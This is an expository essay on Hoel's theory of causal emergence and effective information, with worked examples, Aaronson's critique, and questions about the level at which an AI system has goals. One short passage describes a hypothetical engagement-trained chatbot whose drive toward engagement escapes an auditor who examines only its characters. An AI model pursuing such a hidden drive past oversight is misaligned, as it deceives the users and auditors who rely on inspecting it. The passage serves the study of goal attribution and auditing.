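# Causal emergence and effective information: can a measure of causation pick out the right level of description, and the level at which an AI system has goals?

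## What would it mean for one level of description to be privileged?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and several colleagues have developed the theory of causal emergence since 2013. According to the theory, a coarse description of a complex system can carry more causal information than a detailed one. If so, some levels of description are privileged over others. Critics dispute both the measures and what a high score would prove.

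A computer can be described at several levels. An engineer can describe it as logic gates, a programmer as a sequence of machine-code instructions, and a user as an operating system with windows and files. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) uses this example and adds that most other ways of grouping the machine's parts are junk. Averaging over random parts of different transistors, for instance, gives obscure variables with confusing relations between them. The three familiar descriptions are all true of the machine, and what the higher two describe depends on the circuits, though neither description includes them. Philosophers call this mix of dependence and autonomy "emergence". *Emergent Properties* (O'Connor, 2020) illustrates it with a tornado, which depends at every moment on the dust and debris that make it up. No particular speck matters to the tornado, though, and a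 person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

We can also describe an AI system at several levels. A large language model is the kind of network behind a chatbot. In fine detail, it is a collection of activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each fragment of text becomes a vector (a long list of such numbers) that successive layers of the network update. As a whole, the network is a function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. A broader description could cover an agent, made up of the model and tools such as a browser and a code editor, or a group of agents that divide up a job.

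The goals we attribute to a system can depend on how we describe it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, discuss a standard example from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. An actor-critic system has two parts. Training pushes the actor toward actions the critic scores highly, and the critic toward scores that match the actual reward. So the actor maximizes predicted reward, the critic minimizes prediction error, and neither maximizes reward itself. But the two together behave like a single agent that does, so a reward-maximizer appears only when we describe the system as a whole.

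*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot with a similar structure. A developer trains it to keep users engaged, and it ends up with a simple mechanism that in effect searches the model's repertoire of characters for an engaging one. The system has a drive toward engagement even if no character has the goal of engaging anyone, so an auditor who examined only the characters would miss it.

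A goal attribution is the claim that a system, described at some level, pursues a particular goal. The best-known account of when such claims are justified is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines it as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what a rational agent with them would do. Dennett counts any system whose behavior this strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

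This makes goals depend on an interpreter, as Dennett accepted from the start. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find that too interpretivist, since it seems to make agency depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that formal versions of the idea have the same problem. In one such version, a mouse in a maze pursues cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for cheese" predicts its moves. But this leaves open whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Prediction can also be too easy, since anything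 counts as a perfectly rational agent if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out.

A causal measure looks attractive here. If we could compute from a system's own workings which level is causally responsible for its behavior, the level at which we attribute goals might no longer depend on the interpreter's taste. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what such measures quantify, and they rest on a few definitions.

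### States, transitions and coarse-grainings

A state is a full description of a system at one moment, in whatever detail the describer has chosen. For example, a ceiling fan with a faulty speed control might have three states: off, slow and fast. If the fan is off, it is still off a minute later. If it is slow or fast, it is equally likely to be slow or fast a minute later. A table of these probabilities is the fan's transition matrix. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state, so it adds up to 1.

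| State now | Off next | Slow next | Fast next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Fast | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Off, slow and fast are the fan's microstates, meaning the states in the most detailed description in use. "Micro" is relative to that description, since the fan also has atoms. A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts every microstate into a group and treats each group as one state, a macrostate. The obvious rule here groups slow and fast together as "running". We get the new transition matrix by averaging the rows for slow and fast, then adding their columns. In the new matrix, off leads to off and running leads to running, each with probability 1.

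List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, call a system deterministic if its past up to any moment allows only one possible continuation. The same fan fails this test when described with three states and passes it when described with two.

Other coarse-grainings work less well. If we group off and slow together as "not fast", we lose a distinction that matters, because the chance that the fan is fast a minute from now is 0 if it was really off and ½ if it was really slow. Averaging the two rows gives ¼, which is wrong in both cases. Three states allow five coarse-grainings, counting the trivial ones that group nothing or everything, and Jansma and Hoel give 4,140 for a system with eight states. A theory that identifies the good levels therefore has to rule out many bad ones.

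*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies the same operation to David Marr's three levels of analysis from cognitive science. It groups together all the physical implementations that run one algorithm, then all the algorithms that compute one function. The AI examples need some caution, because coarse-graining describes a system in less detail without changing its boundary. Summarizing a network's activations is a coarse-graining, but going from one model to a group of agents is not, because it adds parts. Comparing an agent with its group this way requires starting from the detailed description of the whole group and coarse-graining that.

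### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. Someone who knows that the fan is slow now has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next minute, because slow and fast are equally likely, while someone who knows that it is off has no uncertainty.

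Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For present and next state it is

I = H(next) − H(next | now)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows the present state. Suppose that the fan is equally likely to be off, slow or fast now. Then the three states are equally likely a minute from now as well, and H(next) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. What remains after one learns the present state is 0 bits if it is off and 1 bit if it is slow or fast, which averages to 0.667. The difference is about 0.918 bits.

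That figure depends on both the fan and the assumption about how often it is in each state. If the fan is always off, there is no uncertainty about its next state, so H(next) and the mutual information are both 0, even though the transition matrix is unchanged.

### Watching a state and setting it

Mutual information by itself measures correlation. To measure causation, researchers use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between the probability of an outcome given that one *sees* something and its probability given that one *brings it about*. Pearl writes the second with an operator, do. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, place this operator on the middle rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactual.

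Forget the fault for a moment and suppose that the fan is simply on or off, that three days in ten are hot, and that the owner runs the fan on every hot day and on no others. A visitor who sees the fan running can be certain that the day is hot:

P(hot | running) = 1

If the visitor instead walks in on a random day and switches the fan on, the chance of a hot day is what it always was:

P(hot | do(running)) = 0.3

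Fans do not cause hot weather, and only the second number reflects that.

This particular gap does not arise for the faulty fan and its three-state table. If the present state covers the whole system and nothing outside it influences both the present state and the next one, then seeing a state and setting it give the same odds for what follows. Jansma and Hoel rely on this when they read a transition matrix as a causal model, and they assume that someone already knows the true matrix.

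The mutual information depends on how often the fan is in each state. A person who only watches a fan that happens to be off will always see it off, and will compute 0 bits. An experimenter who sets the fan to off, slow and fast equally often will get 0.918 bits. The probabilities with which this imagined experimenter sets each state make up the intervention distribution. Effective information, the quantity on which Hoel built the theory, is the mutual information when the experimenter sets all the states equally often.

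### Why the macro level adds no new facts

However one coarse-grains the fan, its microstate fixes its macrostate. For example, if the microstate is "slow", the macrostate is "running". Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums it up in the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" and gives the example of a perfect forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule. The copy may sell for far less at auction, but its colors must be arranged exactly as in the original, because the molecules fix that arrangement.

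The dependence runs only one way. The fan cannot go from running to off without a change of microstate, but it can go from slow to fast while the macro description stays "running". Every coarse-graining has this feature because the rule assigns each microstate to exactly one group.

Hoel's claim that a macro description can carry more causal information than the micro description is surprising, because the micro description settles everything in the macro description and includes detail that the macro description omits. Sceptics can also raise an old philosophical objection, the causal exclusion argument. If the microstate already settles the odds for everything that happens next, the macrostate seems to have nothing left to cause.

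### Four senses of "privileged"

A level of description could be called privileged in any of four senses. Evidence for one sense is often not evidence for another, so it matters which sense each of the following results supports.

The most modest claim is that the privileged level is the most useful compression. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy data compression, like shrinking an image file by dropping detail. One chooses a measure of distortion and a tolerance, then looks for the map that meets them. The best map depends on which details matter to the user. "Running or off" is an ideal description of a fan for a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant left it on, but a poor one for whoever pays the electricity bill, since a fast fan draws more power. Jansma and Hoel say that if higher levels are only good compressions, they are convenient for an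 observer but have no causal relevance of their own.

A level can also be privileged because it is self-contained, meaning that if you know its current state, knowing the microstate would not improve your prediction of its next state. "Running or off" passes this test and "fast or not fast" fails it, regardless of what the description is for. But the full three-state description also passes, as does the useless description that lumps all three states into one and predicts only that the fan will be in some state. Self-containment therefore rules out many bad levels without picking out a single best one.

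Hoel's theory is mainly about which level is the stronger cause. A level is a stronger cause than the one below it if setting the system's state at that level has more reliable and more distinctive effects. In Jansma and Hoel's terms, each intervention should have few possible effects, and most effects should be unique to their cause. Causal strength comes in degrees, and one level can be a stronger cause than another without making the other false. The comparison also depends on the measure's assumptions, including the intervention distribution.

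The strongest claim is that one level is uniquely correct, so that only its causes are real causes or only its goals are real goals. Reductionists hold this about the microscale. Jansma and Hoel reject reductionism because it would make most sciences studies of things that do nothing, and they also reject the relativist view that no level is better than another. For goal attribution, a uniquely correct level would settle the argument over the actor-critic system, either because the whole is the agent and its two parts are not, or the reverse. But there may be no such level. Jørgensen and colleagues note that some writers take individual minds to consist of smaller agents, in which case no level is privileged for agency. A high causal score would also not be enough to show that a level is uniquely correct, since one can grant that a fan's "running" is a stronger cause than "slow" and still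 reasonably think that a slow fan causes air to move.

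## What is effective information, and how can a coarser description score higher?

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information, or EI, in 2003, a decade before Hoel's first paper on causal emergence. They wanted to measure how strongly one part of a system influences another, to help measure how much a brain integrates information. Tononi was also building a theory of consciousness on this integration, so he had to know whether to count single neurons, small columns of neurons, or whole regions as the parts of a brain.

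Hoel worked on this question with Tononi for his doctorate. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) used EI to measure how much a whole system influences its own next state. They compared several descriptions of the same system and found cases in which a coarser one scored higher. Hoel reprinted the paper as the first chapter of his dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2017) restated the theory in terms of interventions and communication channels.

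### The formula

Write n for the number of states and p(i,j) for the probability that state i leads to state j. The imagined experimenter sets the system into each state with probability 1/n. The chance that the system then ends up in state j is the average of column j:

q(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ p(i,j)

If the experimenter sets state i, the odds for the next state are row i of the transition matrix. If nobody knows which state the experimenter set, the odds are q. The distance between the two, in bits, is Σⱼ p(i,j) log₂ [p(i,j) / q(j)], a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much difference setting state i makes to the future. EI is the average over all the states:

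EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i,j) log₂ [p(i,j) / q(j)]

For the faulty fan, setting the state to off contributes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, because it makes a one-in-three outcome certain. Setting it to slow or fast contributes log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. The average over the three states is the 0.918 bits found earlier.

### Determinism and degeneracy

EI can be low for two different reasons, and a little algebra separates them. Splitting the logarithm in the formula gives

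EI = H(q) − average H(row)

which is the earlier formula for mutual information, with H(q) as H(next) and the average entropy of the rows as H(next | now). The largest value that either can take is log₂ n, which is the entropy of n equally likely states. So define

determinism = 1 − average H(row) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(q) / log₂ n

Subtract the second from the first. The ones cancel, and what is left is [H(q) − average H(row)] / log₂ n, which is EI divided by log₂ n. Therefore

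EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Hoel calls the difference in brackets effectiveness. It runs from 0 to 1.

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor, and 0 if every state can lead to every other with equal probability. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same few successors, so that one can't tell from the outcome which state came before. In a completely random system, all states also have the same probabilities of leading to each successor, but degeneracy is 0 because it only measures convergence that makes some next states more likely than others, and here the outcomes are spread evenly.

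Both losses can occur together. In one of Hoel's small examples, which has four states, states 1 and 2 each move at random to state 1, 2 or 3, while states 3 and 4 both go to state 4. Determinism is about 0.60 and degeneracy about 0.10, so effectiveness is 0.5 and the system has 1 bit of EI out of a possible 2.

The factor log₂ n makes EI grow with the number of states. Hoel defends this by comparing a light switch with a dimmer. A switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off has an effectiveness of 1, and so does a dial with 256 positions that reliably sets a bulb to 256 levels of brightness. But the dial gives its user far more control, which is reflected in its EI of 8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch.

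This factor also gives detailed descriptions a head start. A coarse description has fewer states, so its log₂ n is smaller, and it can only win if its effectiveness rises by more than enough to compensate. With m macrostates and n microstates the condition is

effectiveness(macro) / effectiveness(micro) > log₂ n / log₂ m

(Hoel's 2017 paper has this inequality the wrong way round, although the examples in it obey the version here.)

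### Eight states, worked in full

Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. If it is in state 8, it stays there.

First take the uncertainty within the rows. Each of the first seven rows has an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits, and the eighth has none, so the average is (7/8) log₂ 7, or 2.456 bits. Then take q. Each of the first seven columns adds up to 7 × 1/7 = 1, and so does the eighth, so all eight next states are equally likely and H(q) is 3 bits. The result is

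EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.544 bits

Hoel gives it as 0.55. Effectiveness is 0.544/3, or 0.18, and the whole loss comes from noise, since degeneracy is 0.

If we group states 1 to 7 into one macrostate and leave state 8 on its own, the macrostate always leads to itself, and so does state 8. The two next states are equally likely when averaged over both current states, so EI is 1 bit. The coarse description's maximum possible EI is a third of the detailed one's (1 bit against 3), but its effectiveness is more than five times as high.

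A second chain loses the same amount for the opposite reason. Let states 1 to 7 all go to state 1 with certainty, and let state 8 stay put as before. Nothing is random now, so determinism is 1. But q is very uneven: the next state is state 1 with probability 7/8 and state 8 with probability 1/8. The entropy of that is

(7/8) log₂ (8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 0.544 bits

and since the rows have no entropy to subtract, this is also the EI.

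| Description | States | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chain | 8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.544 |
| Merging chain | 8 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.544 |
| Either chain, states 1 to 7 grouped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The match is exact because, in both chains, the only thing about the present that affects the future is whether the system is in state 8. An experimenter who sets the eight states equally often puts the system in state 8 only one time in eight. The answer to "is it in state 8?" is then no seven times in eight, and an answer that predictable carries only 0.544 bits.

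The states in a group don't have to behave alike. Hoel also gives a version of the noisy chain in which the first seven rows all differ, with uneven probabilities and some of the seven states unable to reach some of the others. The eight-state description then has 0.81 bits of EI, and the two-state description still has 1 bit. The gap can be much wider. If the noisy cluster has 999 states instead of seven, the detailed description has about 0.011 bits of EI and the two-state description still has 1 bit.

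### Setting a macrostate

The experimenter can't set the system to "somewhere in the cluster" without setting it to some particular microstate. Hoel's definition of a macro intervention gets round this with an average. To set a macrostate, the experimenter sets each of its microstates equally often and averages the effects:

do(macrostate) = (1/k) Σ do(microstate)

where k is the number of microstates in the group. This is why the coarse transition matrix comes from averaging the rows within a group, as it did for the fan.

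The experimenter then sets every macrostate equally often. In the eight-state chain, that means setting state 8 half of the time and each of the other seven states one time in fourteen, whereas at the micro level each state was set one time in eight. Moving to the macro level therefore changes the intervention distribution over the microstates, a change Hoel acknowledges and calls "warping". The system is now as likely to be in state 8 as not, so learning which is the case gives a full bit of information. Hoel and his critics mainly disagree about whether this kind of gain belongs to the system or to the experimenter.

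To find the best level, one computes EI for every permitted grouping and takes the highest. For the noisy chain, most of the 4,140 candidates score low. Splitting the states into 1 to 4 and 5 to 8 gives about 0.015 bits, because the system moves between the two halves almost at random. Grouping states 1 to 6 and leaving states 7 and 8 separate gives 0.918 bits, the same as the three-state fan and for the same reason. Grouping all eight states together gives 0 bits, since log₂ 1 is 0. So EI rules out the useless one-state description, which passed the test of self-containment.

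The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the size of the system. Four on/off elements have 16 states, which can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. Hoel and colleagues accept that an exhaustive search is not feasible for real biological systems, but they offer some shortcuts. For example, a description with m states can't have more than log₂ m bits of EI, so if the detailed description already scores above that, there's no need to check any description with m states.

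### A network of noisy gates

The main example in the 2013 paper is a network of four such elements, A, B, C and D. Each is an AND gate, a device that switches on when both of its inputs are on, but noise can also switch it on when they aren't both on. A and B are the inputs to both C and D, and C and D are the inputs to both A and B. A noise level of 0.3 reproduces the published figures.

The two halves of the network work independently, so we can compute EI for A and B acting on C and D and double it. If A and B are both on, C and D switch on for certain. In the other three cases, C and D each switch on with probability 0.3, which leaves 1.763 bits of uncertainty about the pair. The average uncertainty over the four cases is 1.322 bits. The four possible next states of C and D have overall probabilities of 0.3675, 0.1575, 0.1575 and 0.3175, with an entropy of 1.896 bits. EI for this half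 is the difference, 0.574 bits, so EI for the whole network is 1.15 bits.

Hoel and colleagues then treat each pair of gates as one element, which is "on" if both gates are on and "off" otherwise. An "on" pair always turns the other pair on. An "off" pair does so only if noise switches on both gates at once, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so most of the noise in single gates doesn't affect the pair. EI for the coarse network is 1.55 bits, a gain of 0.40. In their breakdown, higher effectiveness adds 0.97 bits and having fewer states subtracts 0.57. About nine tenths of the improvement in effectiveness comes from less noise and the rest from less degeneracy.

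EI depends heavily on the choice of grouping. Yuan and colleagues report a second grouping of the same network, also into two elements with two states each, for which EI drops to 0.18 bits. One grouping that gives this figure calls a pair "on" whenever its first gate is on, whatever the second is doing, even though the gates respond to the two inputs together. The 2013 rules don't allow this grouping because it treats "first on, second off" differently from "first off, second on", and a macro description must not depend on which gate is which.

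Emergence can also occur in a network with no noise. Another example in the 2013 paper has six AND gates, which the authors group into three pairs arranged in a ring. Both gates in a pair do the same thing, so the 64 possible states lead to only eight. EI is 2.43 bits for the six gates and 3 bits for the three pairs, each of which copies the pair before it.

Whether a coarser description counts as a case of emergence can depend on which score has to rise. *Flickering Emergences*, a paper on information-theoretic approaches to emergence, uses a rise in effectiveness as its criterion, whereas Hoel and colleagues require a rise in EI itself. Suppose we describe the six gates of the same network with two states, "all on" and "not all on". Each state persists forever, so effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1, its maximum, but EI falls from 2.43 bits to 1. This very crude description is therefore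 a case of emergence by the first criterion but not by the second.

### Grouping over time and leaving things out

A macrostate can group moments as well as states. The 2013 paper has an example with two elements, each of which fires a burst of two spikes after receiving a burst of two. Over a single time step, the elements seem to have little effect on each other, and EI is 0.16 bits. Over two steps, the pattern begins to show, and EI is 1.38 bits. If one then treats two steps as one and calls an element "on" only if it spiked in both, the system becomes perfectly predictable and EI reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

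A model of nine neuron-like elements, in three groups of three, combines both kinds of grouping. The elements are connected to one another and have different rates of spontaneous firing. When the elements are grouped by threes and the time steps by twos, each trio is either inhibited, receptive or bursting. EI rises from 0.59 to 3.51 bits, the largest gain in the paper.

In his 2017 paper, Hoel goes further and counts any description with fewer states as a macro description, including one that leaves out some states or elements. One can hold an element fixed as a background condition, or let it vary inside a larger unit and record only the unit's output, which Hoel calls black-boxing. His dissertation uses the neuron as an example. Many models ignore the signal's path from the dendrites through the cell body to the axon and record only whether the neuron fired. Averaging wouldn't give the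 same result, because a black box takes its state from its output alone.

Hoel's example of leaving out states is another eight-state chain. From states 1 to 6 the system jumps to any of the eight at random, and states 7 and 8 each stay put. EI is 0.63 bits. Modeling only states 7 and 8 raises EI to 1 bit, which Hoel counts as causal emergence. It's a weaker case than the others, since the new model doesn't describe what happens in most of the system's states. Grouping the six random states into one and keeping states 7 and 8 scores higher by his own measure, at about 1.21 bits, and covers the whole system.

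### Causal capacity

How can a description that leaves out detail carry more information? Hoel's answer is that something similar already happens in communication. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that how much information a noisy channel carries depends on how often one sends each signal. If two signals are easy to confuse, it's better to use them less. The channel's capacity is the mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, for the best possible choice of frequencies:

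C = max over p(X) of I(X;Y)

A transition matrix has the same form as a channel, with the present state as input and the next state as output. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any description of the system can reach, where each description has its own intervention distribution. On this view, a macro description works like an error-correcting code, which gives up some speed to gain reliability.

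He illustrates this with a four-state version of the noisy chain, in which three states move randomly among themselves and the fourth stays put. A sender who uses each state as a separate signal sends 2 bits per step, but 1.19 of them are lost to noise and 0.81 arrive. A sender who uses only two signals, "one of the first three" and "the fourth", sends 1 bit per step, and all of it arrives. A message of twelve binary digits takes six steps with the first code and will probably contain errors, while with the second it takes twelve steps and contains none.

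Causal capacity can't exceed channel capacity, because any macro intervention amounts to choosing how often to set each microstate. In the eight-state chain, seven of the eight rows are identical, so the chain can carry only one distinction and its channel capacity is 1 bit. The two-state description reaches 1 bit, so no other grouping can beat it, and there is no need to check all 4,140.

The best EI is generally lower than the channel capacity, since only some intervention distributions correspond to a description. The network of noisy gates has a channel capacity of about 1.56 bits, slightly above the 1.55 of the best grouping. Hoel found the capacity of a larger network of eight elements by simulating millions of random input distributions. As he allowed more kinds of macro description (grouping some elements, black-boxing others, fixing an initial condition), the best EI approached that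 capacity. This is a mathematical result about optimization, and it has a drawback for picking out the right level. The more freedom the modeler has, the higher the best score can be, so the level with the highest EI is only the highest among the descriptions the modeler chose to allow.

The comparison with channels also shows when causal emergence can't happen. If every row of the matrix contains the same probabilities in some order, and every column adds up to the same total, then setting all microstates equally often is already the best choice, so no macro description can score higher. A special case is a system with an effectiveness of 1, in which every state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor.

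This is a serious limit if the fundamental laws of physics work that way, which Hoel treats as an open question. He adds that even if they do, the limit would apply only to completely isolated systems, while real systems receive noise from outside, and that scientists rarely have access to the lowest level. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a case of causal emergence may depend on where one draws the boundary of the system and how finely one can measure it.

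### What the theory claims about the highest-scoring level

The first version of the theory contains several claims about the level with the highest EI, and they differ in strength.

A system shows causal emergence if some macro level has more effective information (EI) than the micro level, and the amount of emergence is the difference in bits. If no macro level does, Hoel and colleagues call this causal reduction, and the micro level is the right one for causal analysis. They hold that the level at which EI peaks is an intrinsic property of the system, and that it is the best level for characterizing the system and for predicting or reconstructing its behavior. Because the microstates fix everything at the macro level, Hoel and colleagues don't claim that anything new enters there.

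Hoel and colleagues also make a much stronger claim. They accept the premise behind the causal exclusion argument, that one shouldn't count the same causation twice, and write that for a given system at a given time, "causation occurs at one level only". But they reverse the reductionist conclusion, arguing that if EI is highest at a macro level, causation at that level excludes causation at the micro level. Researchers may still study the system at any level they find useful, but on this view only one level contains the causes.

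This argument starts from one of the four senses of "privileged", that a level is a stronger cause, and ends with another, that the level is uniquely correct. Given the uniform interventions, the calculations show that the level is a stronger cause, but the claim that it is uniquely correct depends on the exclusion premise, which no value of EI can establish. Someone who thinks that both the pair of gates and the single gates are causes can accept every number in the 2013 paper and reject its conclusion.

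Hoel's wording in 2017 is more cautious. He calls the macro level the most informative causal model for some systems, and suggests that if a brain has such a privileged scale, neuroscientists should focus their experiments on it. In Causal Emergence 2.0, his revised theory of 2025, he no longer picks out a single level and holds that several levels contribute causally.

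## Does the gain come from the system or from the choice of interventions?

In the examples of causal emergence so far, the imagined experimenter sets the microstates with different frequencies at the two levels. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (June 2017) that this difference produces the whole gain.

Aaronson was responding to Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a 2017 article about Hoel's work. Simon DeDeo, an information theorist not involved in the research, told the magazine that desires and beliefs are real causes, and that "a more fine-grained description would actually miss those causes". Aaronson then read Hoel's 2017 paper in full and concluded that its central argument came down to "a normalization issue".

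Setting a system to each microstate equally often is a different experiment from setting it to each macrostate equally often if some macrostates contain more microstates than others. Aaronson wanted both descriptions scored on the same experiment. He said that knowing the microstate then always gives you at least as much information about the future as knowing the macrostate, because you can work out the macrostate from the microstate.

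### The data processing inequality

Aaronson's reasoning is an informal version of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the present microstate and Y the next one. Let U be the group that X belongs to and V the group that Y belongs to. Then, for any frequencies with which the experimenter sets the microstates,

I(U;V) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information. What two variables together tell you about a third is what one of them tells you, plus whatever the other adds once you know the first. Since X fixes U, knowing both is the same as knowing X, so

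I(X;Y) = I(X,U;Y) = I(U;Y) + I(X;Y | U)

The last term is what the exact microstate adds for someone who already knows the group. It can't be negative, because on average learning something never increases uncertainty. Therefore I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Now do the same with the next state. Since Y fixes V,

I(U;Y) = I(U;V) + I(U;Y | V)

and so I(U;V) ≤ I(U;Y). Putting the two together gives the theorem.

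The two leftover terms measure the information lost by coarse-graining. One is the loss from ignoring differences between microstates in the same group, and the other is the loss from recording only the group in which the system ends up. Coarse-graining therefore never increases the information, though sometimes both terms are zero and nothing is lost.

Causal emergence doesn't violate this theorem, and Aaronson didn't claim that it does, because the theorem applies to a single distribution over X, while the micro EI and the macro EI are calculated from different distributions.

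### Matching the distributions

For the noisy eight-state chain, there are two distributions to consider and two descriptions to score, which makes four numbers.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Eight-state description (bits) | Two-state description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every microstate 1/8 of the time | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| States 1 to 7 each 1/14 of the time, state 8 half of the time | 1 | 1 |

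Hoel's comparison takes the top left number and the bottom right one. Within either row there is no gain.

EI leaves out the bottom left entry. If the system is in state 8 half of the time, the next state has an entropy of 1 + ½ log₂ 7, or 2.404 bits. Knowing the present microstate reduces this to ½ log₂ 7, or 1.404 bits, because the other half of the time the system moves at random among seven states. The difference is 1 bit, so the eight-state description gives as much information as the two-state one when the experimenter uses the same settings. The merging chain, which Aaronson used, gives the same four numbers.

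The network of noisy gates behaves the same way. Setting the single gates uniformly gives 1.15 bits at both levels, and setting the pairs uniformly gives 1.55 bits at both.

In these systems the microstates within a group have identical effects, so coarse-graining loses nothing. When their effects differ, the detailed description has more effective information under the same interventions. In Hoel's uneven version of the chain, the first seven rows all differ. Intervening uniformly on the microstates gives 0.81 bits for the eight-state description and 0.544 for the two-state one. Intervening uniformly on the macrostates gives about 1.15 bits and 1 bit. Hoel compares 0.81 with 1, again taking one number from each experiment.

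Aaronson put the point most sharply in a comment under his own post, where he called Hoel's procedure an "unholy hybrid" of two sensible comparisons. The first takes whatever distribution over microstates is natural for the system and coarse-grains it. The second lets an experimenter who intervenes on the system choose the best distribution over macrostates. But that choice is also a distribution over microstates, so the micro description should be evaluated with it too.

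The theorem also gives a one-line proof that causal capacity can't exceed channel capacity. Using the macro experimenter's distribution for both quantities in the middle,

EI(macro) = I(U;V) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C

where C is the channel capacity of the detailed system.

### Hoel's defense

Hoel argued his case at length in the comments and sent Aaronson a five-page response, which Aaronson posted. He returned to the dispute four years later in *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel 2021). There he denies that the two levels should share a distribution, though he doesn't contest the arithmetic.

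In one argument, Hoel extends the analogy with communication. Under the data processing inequality, a receiver cannot recover information that noise destroyed before the message arrived. Hoel treats interventions as messages that the experimenter has yet to send, and a sender can choose a better code. He said that insisting on the same input distribution at every level would be like accusing Shannon of cheating because his theorem lets the sender change the inputs.

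Hoel is right that there's no contradiction here. But Shannon's theorem compares better and worse ways of using one channel, and finding a better code doesn't improve the channel. A receiver who sees the raw signals and knows the code learns at least as much as one who sees only the decoded message. The analogy supports the claim that uniform interventions on microstates are often a poor way to use a system, but not the claim that the macrostates carry something that the microstates, set in the same way, don't.

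His other argument is better, and it concerns what counts as an experiment on a macro variable. Suppose an electrician wants to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb. She puts the switch up half the time and down half the time, the bulb always follows, and she gets 1 bit. Under Aaronson's rule, she would have to derive these frequencies from a uniform distribution over microstates, so she would need to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". If "up" had three times as many, she would have to leave the switch up three quarters of the time and would get 0.81 bits. If it had 999 times as many, she would get 0.011 bits, even though the switch would work equally well in all three cases.

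Hoel gave a version of this in the thread, using two neurons as an example. A researcher who wants to know how far a drug weakens one neuron's influence on the other can measure EI over "firing" and "not firing". On Aaronson's rule, the result would depend on how many subatomic states make up "firing" and how many make up "not firing". In the 2021 primer, Hoel calls this a leak of information between the levels, because a macro experiment would presuppose knowledge of the microscale. Actual experimenters don't work this way. For example, doctors who randomize patients between two treatments don't weight the treatments by their molecular configurations.

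According to Hoel, imposing the macro distribution on the microscale also creates a problem. Suppose a system has four elements, A, B, C and D, and the macro description leaves out D. To match the macro distribution, the experimenter would have to stop intervening on D at the micro level too. The supposed microscale would then be missing an element, and the experimenter would be comparing the macro description with itself. The problem is milder for coarse-grainings, because the experimenter still sets every microstate and only the frequencies change.

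I think the switch argument succeeds against the version of Aaronson's rule that starts from uniform microstates and makes the electrician adjust.

The argument doesn't work against the other version, in which the electrician chooses the frequencies and the micro description uses the same ones. She still gets 1 bit, and someone with a full record of the switch's atoms would predict the bulb at least as well as she would.

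### Counting microstates

The number of microstates also affects Hoel's result. Causal emergence is the difference between the macro EI and the micro EI, and only the micro EI depends on the number of microstates.

Suppose state 8 of the noisy chain is described more finely, as seven states that shuffle at random among themselves. The chain then has fourteen microstates in two clusters of seven. Setting the microstates equally often puts the system in each cluster half of the time, so the micro EI is log₂ 14 − log₂ 7, which is 1 bit. The two-state description hasn't changed and still has an EI of 1 bit, so the causal emergence falls from 0.456 bits to zero.

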